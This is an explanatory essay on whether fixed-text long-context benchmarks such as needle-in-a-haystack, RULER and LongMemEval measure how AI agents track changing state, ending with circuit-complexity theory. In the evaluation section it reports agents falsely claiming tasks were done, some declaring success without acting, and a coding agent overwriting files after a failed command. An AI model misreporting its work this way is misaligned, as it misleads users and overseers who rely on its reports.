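# Do fixed-text long-context benchmarks measure how well AI agents track state in contexts that change as they act?

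## How an agent's context grows, and what the argument claims

Long-context benchmarks test how well a large language model uses a long piece of text. Usually the makers of the benchmark write or assemble the text beforehand, give the model all of it at once and ask a question about it. In the best-known example, needle-in-a-haystack, the model has to retrieve one sentence hidden in many pages of unrelated prose. Much of the long text that models handle today instead builds up as they work. Companies run models as agents, which edit code, query databases or book flights by calling other software, and each request and response is added to the agent's context. Several groups of researchers argue that a good score on prepared text is weak evidence of how well a model will track state in text that grows this way. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument most directly.

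### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. Its context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in a single call, including both input and output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results all count toward that limit. According to the same page, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

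An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), sends it the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or calls a tool, such as a command that prints a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model can make hundreds of calls before it replies to the user. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results in order.

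Codex normally only appends to its context, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. It does this so that the servers can reuse computation they have already done on that prefix. When the working directory changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex appends a message naming the new directory and leaves the earlier message unchanged. The context then holds two statements about the current directory, and only the later one is true. Old statements thus stay in an agent's context after they stop being true, and the agent has to work out which ones still hold.

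The model's own choices also determine what enters its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and describes how the file names, sizes and timestamps that an agent comes across guide where it looks next. If an agent opens the wrong file, that file's contents enter its context and affect its next request. Two models given the same task may be reading quite different texts after a few steps. The same model may also read quite different texts on two attempts, because its outputs vary from run to run.

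A long run eventually fills the context window. The scaffold then uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the trajectory in the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. From then on, the context differs from the trajectory, and the agent no longer has whatever the summary omits unless it fetches it again. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

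### Finding a number and working one out

Suppose an agent manages a warehouse's stock of one product. Its context contains four entries from tool results, and the table shows two ways the warehouse software might have written them.

| Event | Bare log | Log that restates the total |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 40 units | 40 in stock |
| Delivery | 15 received | 15 received, 55 in stock |
| Customer order | 22 shipped | 22 shipped, 33 in stock |
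| Transfer to another site | 8 transferred out | 8 transferred out, 25 in stock |

With only the bare log, an agent has to calculate the current stock as 40 + 15 − 22 − 8 = 25 units. The number 25 appears nowhere in the context, so the agent can't find it by searching.

The state is what is true of the task or environment at a given moment; here it is a single number. State tracking is working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of changes. Retrieval is finding a piece of text in the context that contains the answer, as when someone asks the agent how many units went out with the customer order. In *LEAPS*, a benchmark of state tracking and of learning patterns from past observations, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) define state tracking as computing the final state q_T from an initial state q₀ and transformations m₁ to m_T. In the warehouse, q₀ is 40, the three transformations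 are +15, −22 and −8, and q₃ is 25. Each step is easy, but the task gets harder with more steps because missing one update makes the result wrong. An agent that overlooks the shipment, for example, will report 47. The amount to remember needn't grow with the log, since a clerk could follow ten thousand entries by keeping one running total.

The clerk doesn't need to calculate anything with the second log, because the last line contains the answer. The only difficulty is that 40, 55 and 33 were also correct totals earlier, so the model has to pick the latest. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast in programming terms. Restating the total resembles the assignment x = 25, which overwrites the previous value of x. Recording only the change resembles x = x − 8, which gives the new value only to someone who already knows the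 old one. That paper counts both as state tracking, at different levels of difficulty, but under the definition above, a question about the restated total is retrieval, because the answer is written down. A benchmark labelled "state tracking" may therefore test only retrieval in this sense, so one has to check whether the answer is in the text.

Now suppose the tool replied that 8 units had left, but the database rejected the change a moment later, so the true stock is still 33. The agent answers 25, which is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. Rereading the context won't help, because it contains no trace of the failure. If the tool had returned an error and the model had missed it, the context would have contained evidence of the failure. The mistake also leads to others. When a customer asks for 30 units, the agent declines the order for lack of stock, and the refusal enters the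 context as one more entry consistent with a stock of 25.

Such errors do occur. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry records a user's report from July 2025 that Google's coding agent carried on as if a folder existed after the command to create it had failed, and that the file moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models, over 1,920 trials. Agents reacted as though something had gone wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they reported nonexistent problems at a baseline rate of 26.8%. Prompting the agents to check after every call did not close the gap.

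Many evaluations leave this possibility out. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the agent benchmarks ToolBench and AgentBench assume that a tool's reply matches what happened. The usual safeguard is to grade the state of the environment and ignore what the agent says about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may say in the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

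Agents often claim success when the system's state shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Failures with such false claims made up 44–52% of all failures in the domains where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% in a domain where a simulated user could also check the state. These failures don't always mean that the agent lost track of the state. On AppWorld, a second benchmark in the study, some agents read the state, changed nothing and declared the job finished.

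### Two claims in one argument

Fang and colleagues object that prevalent benchmarks ask models to find isolated facts in documents that have been joined together. Real problem solving, they write, involves tool use and nonlinear reasoning, "creating a context that evolves based on the agent's own decisions". This requires "active state tracking", which they say fixed, human-written texts fail to capture. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) similarly criticize most long-context tests for assuming a static setting, where the model is given all the information at the start or can get it in one retrieval step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, criticize most current evaluations for using short, isolated tasks with rules set in advance.

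The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The computation claim is that an agent must work out answers that its context doesn't contain, while the benchmarks reward finding answers that are there. The own-actions claim is that a context produced by the tested model's own decisions poses problems that a prepared text doesn't. The bare warehouse log, for example, requires computation even though its text is fixed. BrowseComp sends an agent onto the open web to find facts that are hard to locate and easy to verify. The agent's searches determine everything it reads, but the answer is already written on some page.

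| | Text fixed before the test | Text produced by the tested agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is in the text** | Needle-in-a-haystack | BrowseComp |
| **Answer must be computed** | LEAPS (its state-tracking tasks) | LOCA-bench |

The table's cells are less clear-cut than they look. LOCA-bench grades the final state of an environment that the agent has changed, but much of the task is combining facts from several sources, which requires computation but not state tracking in the sense of the warehouse example. RULER and LongMemEval, two widely used successors to needle-in-a-haystack, belong in the left-hand column but mix several kinds of question, and Fang and colleagues themselves credit both with testing state tracking. Their comparison of benchmarks has a separate heading for "evolving context", but they sometimes use "evolving" to mean only that the text describes change.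 They tick Michelangelo and LoCoMo under that heading, for example, though the tested model takes no actions in either.

AgentLongBench also tests models on fixed text. A rule-based simulator plays a guessing game, and the tested models answer questions about the log. Many of the questions require computation, so the results are relevant to the computation claim. They are also relevant to how models handle machine-written tool output. They can't show whether a model tracks state differently when it has taken the actions itself, because none of the tested models played the game.

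It isn't obvious that this should matter. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning that the server holds no memory of the conversation between calls and the model gets the entire text each time. Any single call in a live run is thus a question about a fixed text, and someone could save that text and give the same model the same problem a week later. A model's actions can affect its later performance only by changing the text it gets in later calls, for example through its own mistakes, the files it never opened, or the refused order for 30 units. The own-actions claim therefore has to be that such texts differ from the ones benchmark makers write in ways that change how well models do. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false.

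The dispute is about what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity.

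The computation claim would be well supported if models that all score near the ceiling on retrieval had widely different scores, or all scored far lower, when a fixed text of the same length required a computed answer. Yen and colleagues built LEAPS to look for such a gap. The claim would be weaker if retrieval scores predicted the computed ones, or if the gap closed as soon as models wrote down a running total as they read.

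Poor scores on live tests are weaker evidence for the own-actions claim than they seem. Zeng and colleagues list forgotten instructions, overly cautious exploration and invented details among the ways agents fail as their context grows, and any of these can make a run fail even when the model tracked the state correctly. A better test would start a model partway through a task twice, once with its own history and once with an equally long history that something else wrote and that leads to the same true state. Worse performance with its own history would show that who produced the text matters. If the model does equally well with both, recorded runs can replace live ones, which would save researchers a good deal of money.

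The best evidence against the argument as a whole would be that fixed-text scores predict how agents perform across many models, even after controlling for the models' general ability. A separate objection is that the agent could just query the database. One query returns 33, which corrects for both the failed transfer and any arithmetic mistake. Anthropic describes agents that work in a similar way, keeping file paths and stored queries in the context and loading the data when they need it. If agents can usually do that, both claims could be true and still matter little in practice.

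## What needle-in-a-haystack, RULER and LongMemEval ask a model to do

Part of the computation claim concerns how benchmark makers build their tests, and a reader can check that part without running a model. For each task, the reader can work out the least a program would have to do to get the right answer every time. If searching the text and copying what follows the match is enough, a high score shows that a model can retrieve, but not whether it can track state. The model may well do more than the minimum, but its score won't show that.

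### The needle test

Greg Kamradt ran the original needle-in-a-haystack tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in November 2023. The model must retrieve a statement (the needle) hidden in a longer text (the haystack). *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) describes repeating this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths. The haystack came from essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

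EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that reuses this needle, pairs it with the question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" The question's last eight words are also the needle's first eight. A program could therefore find the needle with an ordinary text search and print the rest of the sentence, without understanding the question or the needle. The procedure also doesn't plant a second, conflicting recommendation, so the model never has to choose which of two statements still holds.

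Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the results as a grid, with the length of the text along one side and the depth of the needle along the other. GPT-4's grid had 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths. Claude 2.1's had 35 of each, up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to fall in long texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1's recall got worse as the texts got longer.

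A second language model graded the answers on a scale from 1 (unrelated) through 3, 5 and 7 to 10 (fully accurate). Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a version of the test in a collection hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same scale. Its contributor found that nearly all grades were the highest or the lowest, and that the grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because they sounded made up. For example, one model correctly repeated a planted sentence about the first band to play on the Moon, and the grader rejected the answer because no band has ever played there. Each model graded its own answers in that experiment, and such grading errors may explain why Mistral's medium-sized model scored below its small one.

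Claude 2.1's low score also came mostly from holding back an answer when it could find the needle. Anthropic added one line to the prompt to begin the model's answer by introducing the most relevant sentence in the context, and the score on Anthropic's version of the test rose from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023). The Decoder attributes the gain to overcoming the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence, especially one that looked out of place.

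### RULER

In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out to test more than this. They built 13 synthetic tasks that software can generate at any length. They ran 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length.

Eight of the 13 tasks are retrieval. Three hide a single needle, three surround the needle with similar ones, one requires four values that share a key, and one requires the values of four different keys. Here is a shortened prompt for a multi-key task, with invented words and numbers:

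```
... essay text ...
One of the special magic numbers for lantern is: 4820913.
... essay text ...
One of the special magic numbers for violin is: 2096647.
... essay text ...
One of the special magic numbers for orchard is: 7315520.
... essay text ...
One of the special magic numbers for granite is: 5583172.
... essay text ...
What is the special magic number for violin mentioned in the provided text?
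```

A program has to find the line containing "violin" and copy the number. The other three lines don't change this operation, but they make mistakes more likely because a language model may return a number from one of them. In the two hardest versions, such lines fill the entire haystack. When Hsieh and colleagues filled the haystack this way, the open model Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, so even pure retrieval can be hard for a model.

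One further task, variable tracking, sounds closer to what an agent needs:

```
The grass is green. The sky is blue. ...
VAR QFT = 61842
...
VAR LMB = QFT
...
VAR ZRA = LMB
...
VAR HKD = ZRA
...
VAR PWC = HKD
...
Question: Find all variables that are assigned the value 61842 in the text above.
```

The right answer is all five names. Each variable in RULER's chains gets a value once and keeps it, so nothing in the text goes out of date, and shuffling the lines would not change the answer. If a text instead set A to 61842, copied A to B, and then changed A to 70355, only B would still hold 61842. To work that out, a reader would have to know what changed and in what order.

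In the configuration that Hsieh and colleagues ran, a program can get full marks without following the links, by listing every name that follows "VAR". There is only one chain and the filler sentences contain no variables, so every variable in the passage belongs in the answer. The scoring checks whether the five names are present and doesn't penalise extra ones. The prompt also supplies the start of the answer, which gives the number of names as five. Models may follow the links anyway, but the standard score doesn't show whether they did. When Hsieh and colleagues gave Yi-34B texts with several chains, where the shortcut stops working, its performance fell sharply.

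RULER describes its variable-tracking task as a minimal stand-in for working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. That needn't involve change, so the task's design isn't a mistake. It is a poor fit only for testing state tracking, which Fang and colleagues credit RULER with doing.

The two word-counting tasks are a better fit. In one, ten words appear 30 times each in a long list and the other words appear three times each, and the model has to name the ten. In the other, it has to name the three most frequent words in a text of made-up words. The text doesn't state the ranking, so a program has to keep a tally and update it as it reads, much as the clerk does with the warehouse stock. Unlike the clerk, though, the model can get by with a rough tally. If it missed a third of the occurrences of a common word in the first task, it would still count 20, far more than three.

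The last two tasks take questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, two older collections of questions about short passages, and mix the passages that contain the answers with other passages. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage.

### Effective context length

RULER is best known for the single figure it gives each model, its effective context length. Hsieh and colleagues define this as the longest length at which the model's average over the 13 tasks exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed the threshold at that length. The most extreme case was LWM, an open model with a claimed length of one million tokens. It found the plain needle every time at 128,000 tokens, but its RULER average was below the threshold even at 4,000.

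The threshold is a convention, and small differences around it can look large. One extended version of Llama 3 70B scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, missed by 0.2 points, and so received an effective length of 16,000. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Hsieh and colleagues also computed the figure separately for each category, using Llama 2's score in that category as the threshold. For GPT-4, which claimed 128,000 tokens, the results were:

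| Category | Tasks | Least a program has to do | Score at 128,000 tokens | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Match keys and copy their values | 84.8% | 32,000 |
| Variable tracking | 1 | List the variable names | 99.6% | 128,000 |
| Word counting | 2 | Keep a rough tally | 79.7% | 64,000 |
| Question answering | 2 | Find the right passages and combine them | 59.0% | 128,000 |
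| All 13 | 13 | | 81.2% | 64,000 |

GPT-4's "effective" context length is thus 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, depending on the task category. It is longest in question answering, where GPT-4 got 59% correct, because Llama 2, the baseline, scored only 49.7%. It is shortest in retrieval, where GPT-4 scored nearly 85%. At full length, GPT-4 did best on variable tracking, which is supposed to be harder than retrieval. No task measured the length up to which GPT-4 could follow a changing state.

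Hsieh and colleagues also ran a plain needle task on the same version of GPT-4 that Kamradt had tested, again with Graham's essays as the haystack. GPT-4 scored 100% at every length, showing none of the weakness that Kamradt had found. The needle was a "special magic number", and the prompt told the model beforehand that such numbers were in the text. As with Claude 2.1, the result seems to depend a good deal on whether the prompt prepares the model to look for something odd.

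*RULERv2* (2025) restructures the test to make failures easier to diagnose. Its three domains are multi-key retrieval, multi-value retrieval and questions over many documents, and each progresses from basic retrieval to complex problem-solving. Variable tracking and word counting are not among its domains. All 31 models, including those with claimed windows of a million tokens, did worse as length grew. They did better when the task was explicitly split into retrieving the relevant material and then solving the problem, and models that reasoned in writing found useful ways to split it on their own. Even the best open-weight models had trouble with basic retrieval and copying, which lowered their scores on the harder levels. A low score on a test of computation may therefore be due to a retrieval failure, and a test of the computation claim has to rule that out.

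### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions that test whether a chat assistant can keep track of changing facts about its users. They also test four other abilities: recalling a single detail, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about dates, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the information.

To create each LongMemEval question, the researchers took one of 164 attributes of an imaginary user, such as pets or commuting, and had Llama 3 70B write a background story around it and propose questions. They kept about 5% of the roughly 1,000 candidates for each question type and rewrote most of those. They then split each answer into the facts it depends on, and had the model play both sides of a chat in which the user mentions one fact in passing while asking for help with something else. For example, a user might reveal that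 they bought a new car by asking about insurance. Annotators edited about 70% of these chats.

Software then shuffles the chats that contain the evidence in with unrelated ones and dates every session. Half of the unrelated chats are simulated conversations about other attributes, and the rest come in equal parts from two public collections, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The S version has around 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question. The M version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, more than even a one-million-token window can hold. The tested model takes no part in these conversations and only answers the question at the end.

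The knowledge-update questions matter most here. Suppose a user says in April that they go to the gym three days a week and in June that they now go four, and the model is asked in July how often they go. The model has to find both remarks, recognise that they concern the same habit despite the different wording, and return the later one. This tests something the needle test leaves out, because the text contains an answer that used to be right but is now wrong. An agent faces the same problem when its context holds an older and a newer message about the working directory.

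It is also a limited test. When the user states the new value, as in this example, the question resembles the warehouse log that restates the total, and the model only has to pick the latest entry. If the user had instead said in June that they had added a day, the model would have had to work out that the new number was four. Wu and colleagues also chose filler that wouldn't conflict with the evidence, and no question draws on more than six sessions of evidence. A history therefore contains only a few changes that affect the answer, whereas a long agent run may change the same file or record dozens of times.

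LongMemEval's grading is lenient in ways that suit a conversation. A language model judges the answers, and it accepts a response that also mentions the old value, as long as the response gives the updated value as the answer. An agent filling in a form has to enter a single value. The judge also accepts an error of one in questions about a number of days, so 19 passes when the answer is 18, whereas a stock count of 24 instead of 25 would be wrong. LongMemEval does test more than retrieval, because the model has to subtract dates in some questions and compare or add up facts from different chats in many of the multi-session ones.

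One experiment shows roughly how much of the difficulty is retrieval. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sessions with the evidence, it answered 87.0% of the questions correctly. With the full S history, it answered 60.6% correctly. The questions themselves account for 13 points of the loss, and having to find the evidence among 115,000 tokens accounts for another 26. GPT-4o lost 30% of its evidence-only score when given the full history, and the four open models they tested lost between 36% and 55% of theirs.

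LongMemEval also tested ChatGPT's memory feature, for which annotators typed in short histories of three to six sessions. On 97 questions, ChatGPT running GPT-4o got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o reading the complete history got 91.8%. ChatGPT generally recorded the relevant fact as soon as it came up, then often altered it later when it compressed its notes. Since the chats were the same in both conditions, the loss came from the system's own notes. Fixed and self-produced text are therefore less distinct than the own-actions claim suggests, because a prepared history can expose errors the system introduces itself, as long as the system has to keep its own record of that history.

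### LoCoMo, MRCR and Michelangelo

Wu and colleagues presented LongMemEval partly as a response to LoCoMo, which has 50 long chat histories between people and asks about single facts, combinations of facts, dates and general knowledge. They object that LoCoMo doesn't test whether a model can reason with updated information about a user. Judged by the fewest operations needed to answer its questions, LoCoMo belongs with LongMemEval's easier question types, although its questions about time may need some arithmetic.

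MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) also tests order. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a long conversation with many similar requests, from which the model has to retrieve one by its number, such as the third request for a poem on a given subject. A program that only searched the text would return all the poems, so it would also have to count the matches, but the matches never change.

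Latent List, from Google DeepMind's Michelangelo suite, goes further by requiring the model to carry out a fixed number of Python list operations scattered through a text of variable length. This tests state tracking in the full sense, though the text is fixed in advance. Michelangelo compares different kinds of filler, and according to Chroma, pairs of list operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than print statements did. This makes sense, because a reader can skip a print statement on sight but has to process both halves of a cancelling pair to learn that they made no difference. Agents' trajectories contain many of these pairs, such as an edit and its later reversal.

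### Longer texts and more realistic distractors

Two studies from 2025 kept the needle format and changed the text around the needle. One, by Chroma, a company that sells a database for retrieving text, isolated the effect of length by keeping the question and needle constant and adding only irrelevant text. In many benchmarks, the problem itself grows with the text. In Graphwalks, for instance, models trace routes through a network, and a longer prompt means a bigger network. Chroma tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, using eight text lengths and 11 needle positions.

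In every experiment, performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar. Chroma measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each. Models could answer the question for even the least similar pairs when the input was short, so the pairs weren't too hard in themselves. Unlike Kamradt, Chroma found that the needle's position made no notable difference.

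One needle was a classmate's tip to write every week, and Chroma planted up to four similar statements around it as distractors, such as a professor's tip to write every day. A single distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the distractors' effects differed more as the input got longer. One distractor was a remark that the user had once thought some other advice was the best but no longer did. It resembles the outdated statements in an agent's context, except that the text marks it as outdated, which an agent's context usually doesn't do.

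Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion that long contexts are unreliable, since its product is a way to keep them short. But it published its code, and the direction of the effect agrees with Anthropic's documentation for models a year newer. According to an account also titled *Context Rot*, the project began with runs of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Late in those runs, the agent repeated mistakes and forgot critical information. Chroma's experiments show that length alone can make a model perform worse on a fixed text, so an agent's own actions need not be the cause of every such failure. The experiments can't show how much of that agent's trouble came from length and how much from what it had written during the run.

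Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Haystack Engineering* that distractors in practice usually come from a search system, which fetches them because they resemble the query. Kamradt's essays, by contrast, had nothing to do with San Francisco sandwiches. The team built haystacks from nearly seven million English Wikipedia articles. Each haystack included the articles needed for the answer, and the remaining space was filled with those a search method ranked highest. Searching by meaning produced harder distractors than searching by keyword. Reordering the results according to the links between articles removed some of the more harmful distractors and raised scores by up to 44%. A needle score therefore depends on the retrieval method as well as the model, and may no longer apply if a builder changes either one.

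Their second experiment lets the model affect what it reads. In each round, the model receives a haystack and its own earlier analyses, then writes a new analysis and a refined query. The search system uses that query to choose the next round's distractors, while the articles with the answer stay in the context throughout. If the model misreads something early, the mistake stays in the record and also affects the next search. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 misled themselves when forced to continue for several rounds. When models could choose when to stop, most chose poorly. Extra rounds generally hurt performance more than extra text in a single round did.

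This result, from a needle-style test, gives some support to the own-actions claim. It doesn't test the computation claim, because the questions are about Wikipedia articles that don't change from round to round, and the model never has to track a state. The design also changes the distractors and the model's record of its own reasoning at the same time, so we can't tell from the overall drop which of them caused it.

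### Scores in 2026

The plain needle test has little left to measure. In 2025, Li and colleagues already described near-perfect recall on such benchmarks as common among models. On LongMemEval, systems that store the history and search it have come close to the maximum score. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published results on the S version as of August 15, 2026. Mem0, Hindsight and Mastra OM scored 94.4%, 94.6% and 94.9%, and the paper's own system, Scroll, scored 94.8% with the model Qwen3.8-Max. With 500 questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so their order means very little. The systems also used different models and judges.

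In the same comparison, the memory system EmergenceMem scored 86.0% with GPT-4o, an old model, reading the retrieved passages and answering. GPT-4o had scored at most 64.0% when it read the whole S history in Wu and colleagues' 2024 experiments. The gain of over 20 points again suggests that finding the evidence is most of what the S version tests, though the two setups aren't identical and EmergenceMem may do more than search. These scores don't show how well a current model does when it reads all 115,000 tokens itself.

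BEAM, a 2025 successor to LongMemEval, is harder and leaves more room for improvement. Its histories run from 128,000 to 10 million tokens, and its questions may require the model to follow changes over time, discard repeated information or add up facts from across the whole history. At 10 million tokens, a basic search-and-read system scored 24.9%, while Scroll scored 73.1%, about five points above the next-best published system. Like LongMemEval's histories, BEAM's are fixed before the tested system sees them.

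### The case for simple tests

These tests are still useful despite near-perfect scores. The maintainers of Inspect Evals were still updating their needle test in February 2026. *Attention with Routed-Memory for Learnable Sparse Control* (2026) uses RULER to evaluate a method that compresses a model's stored record of earlier tokens into a fixed amount of memory. Such a method risks losing details, which a retrieval test detects directly. Lost details would also lower the score on an agent benchmark, but so would bad planning, misused tools and anything else that can go wrong in a run.

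The main advantage of these benchmarks is the control they give researchers. Software can generate a RULER prompt at any length, with any number of distractors, and the invented keys and numbers keep a model from answering from what it learned in training. Chroma could attribute a drop in performance to length because it held the question constant, which is very hard to do with a live agent that chooses what to read. LongMemEval's comparison between the full history and the evidence alone relies on the same control.

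RULER's tasks are also easy to generate and can be scored exactly, because a program can check whether a number is in the output. By contrast, Kamradt's test and LongMemEval both use a language model as judge, and LongMemEval took about 400 hours of human work to construct. However, RULER's simple formatting makes the same problem easier for a model. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify whether RULER's tasks are good proxies for realistic ones, which the later benchmark HELMET examined by correlating scores. They advise against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

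A defender can also argue that an agent has to find the entries in a log before it can add them up, so a low retrieval score is a bad sign for any agent built on the model, even if a high score guarantees nothing. That is a sound reason to keep such tests as a first check, provided the low score really reflects retrieval, which Claude 2.1's score of 27% did not.

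## What theory says about retrieval and state tracking

Looking up a value and working one out can be different kinds of computation, and algebra from the 1960s can be used to distinguish them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) uses that algebra to sort state-tracking problems into four levels of difficulty. The paper determines which kinds of language model can solve each level for texts of any length, then tests real models on StateBench, a benchmark with problems at all four levels.

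### Four short programs

```
write-once     overwriting    self-referential   swaps
let a = 4      a = 4          x = 3              a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
let b = 7      b = 7          x = x + 5          swap a and b
let c = 2      a = 2          x = x + 5          swap b and c
let d = 9      b = 9          x = x + 3          swap c and e
```

In the write-once program, a reader can learn from a single line that b is 7. The needle test and RULER's variable chains work like this.

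When each new value overwrites the old one, a ends up as 2 and b as 9. The reader needs only the latest line that sets the variable, so this is still retrieval. Codex's two messages about the working directory and LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions pose the same problem.

A self-referential update computes the new value from the old one. The theory covers systems with a finite number of states, so a counter has to wrap around. Suppose x stands for a day of the week and returns to 0 after 6. Then x goes from 3 to 1, to 6, to 2. The bare warehouse log has the same form, except that stock doesn't wrap around.

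In the swap program, the five variables hold 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 after the first swap; 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 after the second; and 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 after the third, so c ends up holding 5. A reader can do additions in any order, but reversing the order of the last two swaps would leave c holding 1.

### Word problems

The formal version treats each line as an update that can be applied to any state. A finite monoid is a finite collection of updates that includes "do nothing" and in which any two updates in a row have the same effect as a single update from the collection. A light switch has two updates, "leave it" and "flip it", and two flips in a row have the same effect as leaving it. The word problem for a monoid is to find the single update that has the same effect as a long string of updates. For the switch, the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd.

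In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes proved that every finite monoid can come from a cascade of indivisible parts, roughly as every whole number comes from primes. In a cascade, what one part does with an update may depend on the current state of another. A problem's level depends on which parts it needs:

| Level | Name in the paper | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | r-trivial | A latch that stays set once something sets it |
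| Overwriting | Aperiodic | A cell that holds whatever someone wrote last |
| Self-referential | Soluble | The same cell, plus counters that wrap around at a prime number |
| Swaps | General finite | All of these, plus reorderings that don't break down into counters |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. The swap program has five variables because reorderings of four or fewer objects break down into counters, which formally puts swaps among four variables in the next simpler level.

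### What a transformer can do in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, all positions gather information from earlier positions in parallel, a step called attention. A longer text increases the computation in each layer but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps is the same for ten updates as for ten thousand.

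Three of the four levels have shortcuts that fit this design. For write-once values, one layer can check whether something occurs anywhere in the text. For overwriting, one layer can give later matching lines higher scores and select the line with the highest score. For self-referential updates, the model can count how often each number appears instead of applying the updates one by one. The example program contains two 3s, including the starting value, and two 5s. These add up to 16, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The StateBench paper gives a construction that does this in eight layers for any prime modulus and any text length. Counting doesn't solve the remaining level, swaps, because the same swaps in a different order can give a different result.

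Whether swaps have a cleverer shortcut is an open question about circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines a majority gate as one that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows counting within a single layer. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, using gates with two inputs. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites Barrington's 1989 proof that composing reorderings of five objects is complete for NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC1.

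Most of the stronger claims about what transformers can't do depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The conjecture was apparently still open in November 2026, even though AI systems were then settling many old problems in the field. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) covers several of that week's results, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, but not this separation.

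The other assumption is about precision, the number of bits a model uses for each internal number. Fixed precision is the same for every text length, while log precision grows with the logarithm of the length, which is enough to store a position or a count (about 16 bits for 64,000 updates). The table gives the levels that a single model can handle at every length.

| Model | Precision | What it can express | Depends on TC0 ≠ NC1? |
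|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with standard attention | Fixed | Write-once problems, and under some rounding rules part of overwriting | No |
| Transformer with standard attention | Fixed, except inside the attention sums | Part of overwriting, never all of it | No |
| Transformer with standard attention | Log | At most self-referential problems; the exact extent is unknown | Yes |
| Transformer with idealised attention | Log | All self-referential problems, and nothing harder | Only "nothing harder" |
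| Gated DeltaNet, restricted | Fixed | All overwriting and some self-referential problems; the upper limit is unknown | No |
| Gated DeltaNet, unrestricted | Fixed | All four levels | No |

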